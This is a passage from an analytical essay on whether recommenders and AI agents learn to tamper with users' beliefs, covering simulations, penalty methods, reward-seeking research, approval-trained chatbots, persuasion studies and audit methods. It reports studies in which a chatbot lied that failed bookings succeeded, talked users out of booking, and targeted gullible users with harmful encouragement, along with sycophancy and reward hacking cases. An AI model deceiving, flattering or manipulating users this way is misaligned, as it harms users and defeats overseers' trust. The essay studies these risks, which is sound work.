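which means p above about 1.026. An effect of 2.6% per post is enough, provided that it never wears off. The paper doesn't give the average factor used in the simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learner with a crude policy that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever has done best. The two earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because the learner kept settling on tampering across several rounds of retraining, even though a policy without tampering would have done about as well. But the crude policy also influences users. Its ten random picks show a left-wing user about three right-wing posts, which polarise the user just as much as deliberately chosen ones would.

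### Users who can be won over or leave

The result depends heavily on how simulated users react. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by an earlier version of that paper, gives users more ways to respond. Their beliefs lie on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). Posts close to a user's beliefs pull those beliefs closer, and distant posts push them away. Posts have more effect on users who have clicked often, and users who see too many posts they don't like may quit.

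Sparr trained three deep Q-networks that differed only in which clicks earned a reward, then tested them and two simpler recommenders on 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Click rate | Users who quit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written: sample, then show the favourite type | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded only for clicks on extreme posts | 59% | 18% |
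| Rewarded only for clicks on moderate posts | 51% | 23% |

The network rewarded for any click changed users' beliefs little on average. Users clustered around two positions, one moderately left and one slightly right, and fewer held extreme views at the end than at the start. The reward therefore gave this long-horizon learner no good incentive to polarise its users, even though it could have done so.

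The network rewarded only for clicks on extreme posts did polarise users. It showed moderate users moderate posts until they trusted the platform, then switched to extreme ones, and most of those who stayed ended up near −0.8 or 0.8. Sparr argues that the lower click rate and higher losses are reasons not to deploy such a system. However, an operator who wanted to polarise people would have lost only one percentage point in click rate.

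### Forecasting how a recommender will change people

Both of these simulations rest on rules of influence that their designers wrote by hand. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted platforms to learn the rules from their own logs, so that they could forecast a recommender's effect on users before launching it. The method works as follows:

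1. Collect a log of the lists of items that users saw and what they chose from each list.
2. Train a neural network to read a user's history and estimate their current preferences.
3. Convert those preferences into predicted choices with an assumed formula, in which people are more likely to choose items that match their preferences. Adjust the network until the predictions fit the log.
4. To forecast a new recommender, let it pick a list, draw a simulated choice, add both to the history, and repeat.

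The formula in step 3 carries a lot of weight, because nobody can observe preferences directly and different preferences can produce the same choices.

Forecasting a change in preferences still doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore define *safe shifts*, changes in preferences that the designers trust not to be harmful, and treat departures from them as a warning. One reference point is the user's initial preferences, in which case only unchanged preferences count as safe. The other is *natural preference shifts*, the changes that would have happened without the recommender. Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who could look through everything on the platform and choose freely. No such person exists, so they use a user who gets random recommendations instead.

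They then give a recommender three scores for the items users choose, based on the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and their natural preferences. If a user now loves items they would initially have disliked, the first score is high and the second is low.

The experiment used simulated users, whose true preferences were known. The simulation represented preferences as directions on a circle. Users gradually adopted preferences that made their feed more satisfying. When their preferences lay in either of two regions of the circle, they chose more consistently, which raised engagement. Under random recommendations, most users drifted towards the region with the smaller increase in engagement. The long-horizon recommender, trained by reinforcement learning with γ = 0.99, drove them to the region with the larger increase.

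| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the summed score, the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, and the myopic one did 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon one. The myopic recommender, with a horizon of one step, pushed preferences in the same direction as the unpenalised long-horizon one, but the longer horizon made the shift much worse.

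The sum behind these percentages includes engagement, on which the long-horizon recommender did best, so it understates how much that recommender influenced users. The penalised recommenders were trained on this same sum, so the 40% gap mainly shows that the training worked.

The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this drop "slight", but it left the penalised long-horizon recommender with 8% less engagement than the plain myopic one. When the team trained on users simulated with the learned model, as a platform would have to, engagement fell by only 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48.

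The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one's score. It predicted a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender trained on its simulated users, when the true figure was 3.36. Its prediction for the penalised counterpart was close, at 15.15 against a true figure of 15.52. A platform that relied on these forecasts would have underestimated the problem with the unpenalised recommender.

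### From simulated users to real ones

These simulations do not show that a deployed recommender tampers with its users. In every simulation, the designers decided how posts change people, and where tampering emerged, they had also made it increase the recommender's reward. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to tamper, and that real settings may differ. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, polarisation never fades and users cannot leave.

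The learning problem was also small. A table of values can handle six counts and three possible actions, but a video platform chooses among millions of items for people it knows only through noisy records. In the break-even calculation, if the strong-left user saw 300 posts rather than 30, a right-wing post would break even with a lasting effect of only 0.25%. A longer horizon therefore makes weaker influence worthwhile, but noise makes weaker influence harder to learn. Reliably detecting a 2.6% effect takes about 35,000 people who have seen the post and 35,000 who haven't, while detecting a 0.25% effect takes about 3.7 million in each group.

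The largest platforms do have that many users, but logs alone are rarely enough to identify what caused a change in behaviour. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes a version of this problem that economists have worked on since the 1980s. If a viewer who watched three crime dramas watches a fourth, the first three may have given them a taste for the genre, or the viewer may have liked it all along.

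Clicks are an imperfect guide to preferences. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the topics that 698 users of personalised news recommenders had said they wanted with the topics they clicked on. For 77% of users, the topic they clicked on most was one they had asked for. But on average, only 23% of the topics on either list were on both. Both lists are snapshots, so they can't show whether anyone's preferences had changed.

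Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that their environment is highly abstracted and reveals little about how tampering would look on a real platform. They wanted to test whether tampering is the better policy when users can be polarised. They chose simple Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas a deep network might have settled on a harmless one by accident. This is a fair defence of the simulation as a proof of possibility, but it does not show whether the networks that platforms use would find a tampering policy among millions of videos.

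In the nearest thing to a real case, Maystre and colleagues built the effect into a podcast recommender at Spotify. Their design rests on the hypothesis, explained in *Impatient Bandits*, that recommendations satisfy people in the long run by helping them form listening habits with particular items. One model predicts whether a listener will try a podcast, and a "stickiness" model predicts how strong the later habit will be. The system thus favours podcasts partly for how they will change the listener's behaviour. If a new habit counts as a changed preference, this is close to user tampering as defined above. That definition also covers welcome changes, and few people would object to a weekly podcast that they enjoy.

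In the bedtime-video experiment, which involved real users, Luo and colleagues traced the lasting rise in use partly to changes in the mix of video categories in people's feeds, and they argue that persuasion or novelty alone wouldn't explain the pattern. This is good evidence of influence through a recommender, but not that the recommender learned to tamper with users, because people at the platform started the campaign.

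### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to keep the recommender myopic. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates the problem this prevents with Bob, a user whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy post at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100. Converting him increases total reward only if the system counts his ratings of at least three posts. The paper proves a more general result: under certain conditions, if a changed user yields more reward on average than an unchanged one, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to change them.

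But a myopic recommender also fails to account for later harms, such as the weariness that the catchy teaser caused in users, and it gives up gains in engagement and retention like those Wang and colleagues measured at Pinterest.

Penalising shifts keeps the long horizon but requires a user model and a trustworthy baseline. Random recommendations are a questionable way to estimate natural shifts, because in Sparr's simulation they drove every user off the platform within about 80 posts. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues criticised their own earlier use of natural shifts as a baseline, because it rules out helping people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone and can still reward unwanted influence. They compared eight objectives and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.

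Another proposal is to reward the recommender for the clicks it predicts the user would make with their original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't increase its reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the prediction model on posts offered individually, so that its predictions don't include the effect of earlier posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change on their own. Someone who takes up politics without the recommender's influence would keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

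*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this idea. Designers first mark part of the state, such as political beliefs, as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. They then train the system on the reward it would have received if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour. This reward excludes any gain from changing the delicate part but keeps gains made in other ways.

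A simple illustration of a path-specific objective is an agent fetching an ice cream. The long way earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts, and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short way.

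In the example of casual and hooked users, suppose a path-specific system treats being hooked as delicate and scores every later visit as if the user stayed as they are today. Showing a casual user a teaser then loses 0.2 with no later gain, so the system shows useful items. But it has no reason to free a hooked user. When teasers tire hooked users and earn only 0.45, the planner with γ above 0.5 switches to useful items, while the path-specific system keeps showing teasers. The path-specific system also shows the catchy teaser that earns 0.6 immediately, which hooks people as a side effect.

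Farquhar and colleagues found the same limitation when they tried their method on Krueger and colleagues' toy news site. The method slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it. It caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because users in that simulation always become more interested in what they see. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that.

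On a real platform, designers would also need a causal diagram of their users and a way to observe beliefs and interests. Experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects that unfold over several steps, so designers would have to rely on a simulator or further assumptions. They would also have to decide which aspects of a user to treat as delicate. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but left the recommender free to build loyalty, because they thought people may fairly come back to a good service. A platform that counted compulsive use as loyalty could apply the same method and still train its recommender to encourage compulsive use.

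## How general agents differ from recommenders

The recommenders described so far choose among existing posts, videos or notifications, inside one company's apps, to raise engagement or retention. General agents have fewer limits, but a system can lack one of these limits and still have the others. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, plans many moves ahead but can only play board games. A chatbot can write almost anything, but its training may have rewarded each reply separately.

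### Choosing posts or writing them

A ranker might pick one post from 2,000 candidates, while a chatbot writing a 100-word reply from a vocabulary of 10,000 words picks from 10⁴⁰⁰ possible replies. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible replies.

An agent that writes its own messages can tell users things that a feed ranker can't. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to win approval from simulated users who wanted to book something, such as a flight. When its booking tool returned an error, which the users couldn't see, the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to discourage them from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such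 weather. A feed ranker could discourage someone only if a suitable post about New York already existed, and no post could tell one particular traveller that their booking had succeeded.

On popular subjects, the gap between choosing existing posts and writing new ones is smaller than it looks from the numbers. If making someone angry about immigration would raise engagement, a ranker can choose from thousands of posts, many by people who are very good at making others angry. The ability to write a new message matters most when the best message depends on one person's circumstances or on what they just said.

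A ranker outputs a list of posts, so it affects the world only through the people who see them. An agent with tools can also run programs, send emails or spend money.

### Looking ahead

The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that AI agents can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, could complete tasks of about 50 minutes half the time and tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time. The task length at a 50% success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would reach nearly seven hours by December 2026. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

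A recommender with a long reward horizon can't necessarily carry out long plans. Spotify's podcast recommender optimises for listening over months, while a coding agent may finish a day's work in an hour. But the agent has to make many decisions that depend on one another. If it misreads a file early on, everything it builds on that file may fail, and it has to notice the mistake and go back to fix it. The podcast recommender makes one decision and treats the rest of the app's behaviour over those months as fixed.

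### Predicting what happens next

Feed rankers probably predict people's immediate reactions better than any chatbot could, because they learn from records of billions of past reactions. Most don't predict how a person will change afterwards. The music planner that Matveev and colleagues tested on recorded data does simulate the rest of a session, but it models only listening.

Language models have a broader but vaguer picture of people than recommenders do, learned from text. Williams and colleagues relied on it when they used language models to simulate the users. For one setting, they had to switch to a stronger model because the smaller one wasn't realistic enough.

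With this kind of knowledge, an agent might not need to learn slight effects on users from a platform's own data, where noise makes them hard to detect. For example, a language model has already learned from its training text that cliffhangers bring audiences back. This may be wrong for a particular user, but the model could try cliffhangers without first detecting their effect in the platform's logs.

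### Shah and Vendrov on new situations

Ivan Vendrov and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in 2021 about whether recommenders can plan. In an earlier essay for effective altruists, Vendrov and Nixon had argued for work on recommenders that serve what users would want on reflection. They expected this work to help with aligning far more capable AI, because both problems require learning from limited human feedback and withstanding manipulation by outsiders. Recommenders also have billions of users, so researchers could quickly find out which ideas work.

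Shah doubted that much would carry over, and he also doubted the evidence that recommenders do harm. He thought the core of the alignment problem was how to align a system that acts deliberately and "creates plans in new situations", which recommenders don't do.

Vendrov called this the real crux. He said a small but growing share of recommenders were trained by reinforcement learning, and that these could certainly generate and carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. They also constantly faced new situations, unlike agents in the toy environments that alignment researchers often use. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this, since most reinforcement learners Shah had come across seemed to repeat what had worked before. He allowed possible exceptions only among the largest: AlphaZero, and the video-game players OpenAI Five and AlphaStar.

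Vendrov is right that recommenders can produce new sequences, but this proves little about planning. There are about 10³⁰ ways to show someone ten videos in order from 1,000 candidates, so even a random recommender produces a new sequence almost every time. A sequence counts as a plan only if it works because of how its steps fit together, and no published live test of a recommender shows this. The closest case is Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated Q-learner, which polarised users first and collected the clicks later, even with users it hadn't trained on. But these new users differed from the training users only in how likely they were to click on three kinds of post.

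Feeds change constantly, but a new post usually resembles old ones, and platforms keep retraining their recommenders. Facebook, for example, retrained its notification system every day. The app still shows an item, and the user still reacts in one of a few familiar ways. If X added a new button, its ranker couldn't predict who would press it until engineers gave the network another output and collected data.

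Shah's reply has held up less well as a statement about reinforcement learning in general. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, taught a small transformer single steps for rewriting strings of symbols, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. Because they had designed the training data, they could check every step for strategies the model had learned earlier. An earlier version of the study, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, reports that reinforcement learning solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. By comparison, training the model on its own successful answers, which is about as close as one can get to repeating what worked, produced early gains that then levelled off.

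A reinforcement learner can also learn to plan without being designed to. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained simulated animals to find food and survive in procedurally generated arenas. The networks had no separate model of the arena to search, but they learned to remember several food patches and to act in ways that implied planning. The team could detect this only with analysis tools inspired by neuroscience.

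YouTube's REINFORCE recommender also learned without a separate model of the user, and its design doesn't rule out implicit planning. But a foraging agent can practise endlessly in a simulator and gets clear feedback, while YouTube's system had only noisy logs. Shah's description therefore probably still fits the recommenders that companies have written about, because of how those companies train them. Better simulators of users or longer training could change that.

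### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designed *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small puzzle games, to test how players handle new situations. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and required each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set.

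Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. For each level the score is

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the player's number of actions and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed the level. Later levels count for more. Here is an invented result for a game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
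| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 120 | 6.25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% |

The agent finished four of the five levels, but its weighted average is 4/15, or 27%. Because of the squaring, slow solutions add almost nothing to the score, and the test stops an agent that uses five times as many actions as people do.

In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%. An agent that completed only the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as people needed, would score about the same. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished all its levels. An average person would therefore not complete every game.

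Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

The set-up matters because people can build much of the intelligence into it. In early tests, researchers studied three of the public games and then built a harness, software that guides a model through a task. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) notes that newer harnesses do well on the public games. The foundation doesn't accept public-game scores on its official leaderboard, however, because designers can tailor a system to games they have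 seen. Feed ranking is a bit like the harness that failed to transfer, because engineers have already decided what the actions are and what counts as success, and the network learns the rest.

A feed ranker couldn't take the test because it can't press keys. But the test also leaves out most of what a recommender deals with, since the games contain no people and most take a human a few minutes. A high score shows that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but not that it can predict how six months of angry posts would change someone.

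### One goal across many tasks

Companies train language models on many tasks, and what a model learns on some can affect how it behaves on others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas covered in training. Harmful behaviours that Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned on one kind of problem also regularly appeared on others.

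Getting reward is itself a goal that could spread especially well. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, which people often confuse. A reward-hacking system gets high reward in a way its designers didn't intend, while a reward-seeking system reasons about what would be rewarded and acts on that. His example of hacking without seeking is a well-known boat in a video game, which spun round collecting points but had no concept of a reward. Kuaishou's OneRec also hacked its reward without seeking it when it learned to raise its reward model's score far more than time in the app.

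Variety in training may explain why agents would learn reward-seeking and recommenders wouldn't. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

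An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. Let p be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about reward. In the simplest version of such a model,

change in p ∝ p(1 − p) × (average reward with such reasoning − average reward without it)

so reward-seeking spreads when it pays better than the alternative, which is a set of tricks for each task. Both improve with practice. Suppose a company can afford 10,000 training attempts. If they all go on one task, the tricks for that task can get up to 10,000 attempts' worth of practice. Spread over 100 tasks, each set of tricks gets at most 100, while the skill of working out what a grader wants can improve on all of them. The more tasks there are, the rarer reward-seeking can be at the start and still take over.

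The argument holds only if reward-seeking gets more reward on average than the tricks do and transfers between tasks at least as well. In this model, reward-seeking can also beat the tricks on a single task if it starts with an advantage and they improve slowly, or if it improves very fast. Neither case seems likely for a feed ranker. Its training rewards accurate predictions of clicks and replies, so reasoning about the grader would add nothing to predicting them directly, and its inputs don't describe how its training works.

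Experiments on real models have had mixed results so far. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Neither experiment varied the number of training tasks, which is what the prediction is about.

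### Chatbots trained on approval

A language model trained on users' approval has an objective like a recommender's, but it can write its own text, as an agent can. Williams and colleagues tested what such a model would learn in four settings: therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions. These covered 28 narrower situations and 128,000 opening prompts. The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, simulated users gave the model's replies a thumbs up or down, and the team trained the model on those ratings.

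Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted to hear that. It also stopped mentioning the drawbacks of risky choices when asked about them. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Few real users would approve of such replies, so the team also tried making only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and treated the other 98% properly. The incentive to do this is small. For example, if 98 users in 100 approved only of sound advice and two approved only of encouragement, a chatbot that gave everyone sound advice would win 98 thumbs up, and one that could tell the users apart would win 100. The prompts described the users' characters, but the result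 held even when they didn't call the gameable ones gullible.

Foresight played no part in the therapy results because each conversation consisted of one reply and one rating, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. The bookings and the advice on risky choices took two steps. When the team tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase much, but they attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. So a system can learn to manipulate people without looking ahead if it can write any text and people sometimes reward the wrong thing. A personalised ranker also uses each user's history, so it could target the same 2%, but only with existing posts.

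Neither remedy for the harmful behaviour worked well. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced it, even when that made up 75% of the data, although the model's scores on safety benchmarks improved. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model when 2% of users were gameable.

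These experiments all used simulated users, in settings where the researchers expected problems. The researchers acknowledge that the setting about risky choices is unrealistic, because users who took the risk always had a good experience. The experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but it may go wrong less often with real users.

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had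 felt that something was slightly off, but users in small A/B tests liked the new version, and OpenAI launched it. This is the same outer loop as in feed ranking, and it likewise favours whatever does well in a short test.

### How persuasive conversation is

Experimenters have measured persuasion separately from flattery. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Conversations changed attitudes 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model did, and a written message is roughly what a feed can offer.

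Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it on how to persuade made it up to 27% more persuasive. In one training method, which resembles a feed ranker, the model drafted several replies at each turn and a second model sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the person made little difference. The most persuasive versions made the most factual claims and also got more of them wrong.

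Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a larger role for tailoring in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their experiment, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the debates where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as people were. The two studies measured different things, but I would put more weight on Hackenburg and colleagues' study because it is far larger.

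In both experiments, people had agreed to take part and gave the conversation their full attention. Someone scrolling through a feed looks at each post for only a second or two, but does so every day for years. Neither experiment shows whether a focused conversation or years of brief exposure has the larger total effect.

### Recommenders that talk and feeds that generate

Some systems now combine a general agent with recommenders. In *Recommender AI Agent* (2023), Huang, Lian and colleagues used a language model to converse with the user, determine what information is required, and call ordinary recommenders to find and rank items. The system can respond to a request that no engineer anticipated, though it still recommends existing items. A recommender that merely uses a language model's architecture doesn't have this ability. X's Phoenix, for example, is based on Grok-1's architecture but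 outputs only predicted user actions.

Vendrov and Nixon had imagined a similar system, in which a user would tell the recommender that they wanted to get fit or spend more time with friends, and it would adjust its suggestions to help. They warned that a system that can serve people's long-term goals can also become deeply embedded in their lives. The operator can also give it instructions in plain language, and can write "keep this person coming back" as easily as "help this person get fit".

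Generated feeds remove the other limit, the supply of posts. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a similar feed. OpenAI wrote that users could instruct Sora's recommender in ordinary language and that the company was not optimising for time spent in the feed. In both apps, people asked for the videos and a recommender then ranked them, so generating and ranking were still separate steps.

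If a company trained the generator itself on engagement, the generator and the recommender would merge. Like human creators, the generator could then rework its own teasers until casual users preferred them to useful items. It would lack the creators' foresight and optimise only for the next reaction, but the user would still end up hooked.

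## How to test what a recommender can do

A bandit and a planner can serve the same feed, as the catchy teaser example showed, so observing a feed isn't enough to tell whether the system plans ahead. Researchers can also read code, run automated accounts, reanalyse old logs, or reorder what real people see. Most of these methods don't test for planning, but they narrow down what a ranker could be doing.

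### Code and documents

Code can show what number a company trained its ranker to increase and how far into the future that number reaches. As with Pinterest's ranker, that time horizon may be visible only in the code that builds the training labels.

Sometimes the objective isn't in the code. Twitter released its ranking code in 2023 without the engagement formula, which it had to publish separately, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

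Narayanan also explained why it's hard to infer effects from the exact numbers in code. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. That didn't mean those posts got two to four times as many readers, because a score affects reach through a feedback loop between users and the ranker. The increase could have been smaller or larger, and only Twitter could have measured it, with a live experiment.

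He thinks data affects a model's behaviour much more than code does, and that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. This is plausible for systems that all predict the next click. It fails when the objectives differ. In the example of casual and hooked users, the bandit and the Q-learner could learn from the same log and show casual users opposite things.

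The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also requires the largest platforms to publish risk assessments and outside audits every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and describes a searchable library that Tech Policy Press has built to help. Searching it for reward horizons would be an easy first step. But even a frank document could only describe what a company trained its ranker to do, not what the ranker learned.

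### Audits with automated accounts

Automated accounts, or bots, can measure what a recommender serves. Early audits of YouTube had bots or people follow its recommendations blindly, and found them politically biased. Studies of real viewers found that, on average, their consumption of radical videos didn't increase over time. Neither method could show what the same person would have watched without the recommender.

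Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an audit that makes this comparison:

1. Take 120 videos that a real person watched in a row, from a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen records.
2. Have four accounts watch the first 60, so that YouTube has the same information about each of them.
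3. Let one account continue with the person's own next 60 videos. The other three follow rules: always play the top video in the sidebar, pick at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, or pick at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
4. Compare how partisan the last 60 videos are.

If the accounts that follow recommendations end up watching videos that are more partisan than the ones the person chose, the recommender is pushing towards partisanship. The team ran this test on 125 histories, 93 of them from a group that watched a lot of far-right videos. On average, the rule-following accounts watched videos that were less partisan than the ones the person chose, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. With the top-of-sidebar rule, each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so thirty extra videos would widen it by roughly one standard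 deviation (0.08). The gap hardly changed over the 60 videos.

A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user's viewing changes. Accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then watched videos from a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but made no difference in the sidebar.

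Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences. The experiment is good evidence that the recommender, as it was in early 2023, did not push viewers towards the far right over a few dozen videos. It is much weaker evidence on whether YouTube changes people. The control account replays the history of a person who had already been using YouTube and its recommendations, perhaps for years. If those recommendations shaped the person's tastes, the experiment can't separate that effect from the person's own preferences. The bots also have no tastes for the recommender to change, because a script decides what they watch next.

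The bots also did several months' worth of viewing in two or three days. That may not matter for a ranker that predicts the next click, but the bots' pattern of visits would have been very unusual input for one trained on return visits.

Audits could still look for signs of foresight. A bot could record a detour like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, where the recommender polarised left-wing users by showing them right-wing posts. But the bot couldn't show whether the detour changes anyone, and a recommender that is only exploring might take similar detours.

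### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Companies often want to know how a new policy would perform before they let it near users. A log shows only what happened under the old policy, so they reweight it. Suppose an old recommender showed post A on 900 visits and got 45 clicks, and showed post B on 100 visits and got 8. A new policy would show each half the time. Each record of A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 and each record of B a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, which gives

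45 × 0.556 + 8 × 5 = 65 clicks per 1,000 visits

This is importance weighting, which YouTube also used when training a recommender with REINFORCE. If the old policy's probabilities are known and it had some chance of showing each item the new policy might show, the estimate is right on average. But it depends heavily on rare records. One more click on B would have raised the estimate from 65 to 70.

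Over a sequence of visits, the weight for a reward is the product of the ratios for every recommendation up to that point, because the new policy would have had to make all those choices to bring the user there. This product and its variance can grow quickly. For example, if the old policy chooses between two posts by tossing a coin and the new one picks the first post 75% of the time, each ratio is 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average ratio is 1 and the average squared ratio is (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25, so the variance of the weight after T visits is 1.25ᵀ − 1.

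| Visits in the sequence | Variance of the weight | What a million logged sequences are roughly worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 800,000 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 107,000 |
| 20 | 86 | 11,500 |
| 50 | 70,000 | 14 |

The last column shows how many sequences collected under the new policy itself would give about the same precision. Although the two policies in this example are quite similar and have only two posts to choose from, a million sequences of 50 visits give only about as much precision as 14 collected under the new policy.

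Another method is to train a model of how users respond and run the new policy on that model. This gives steadier estimates, but they can be badly wrong if the new policy leads to situations that are rare in the log. A third method, called doubly robust estimation, starts with the model's estimate and corrects it using the reweighted log. The result is right on average if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are accurate.

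Matveev and colleagues applied all three to their music recommenders. In the log, the old recommender's average discounted reward was 0.59 per session. The table compares their long-horizon recommender with a supervised one trained only on tracks people had liked or finished.

| Method | Supervised | Long-horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 1.33 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Model of users | 0.538 | 0.540 | 0.2% |
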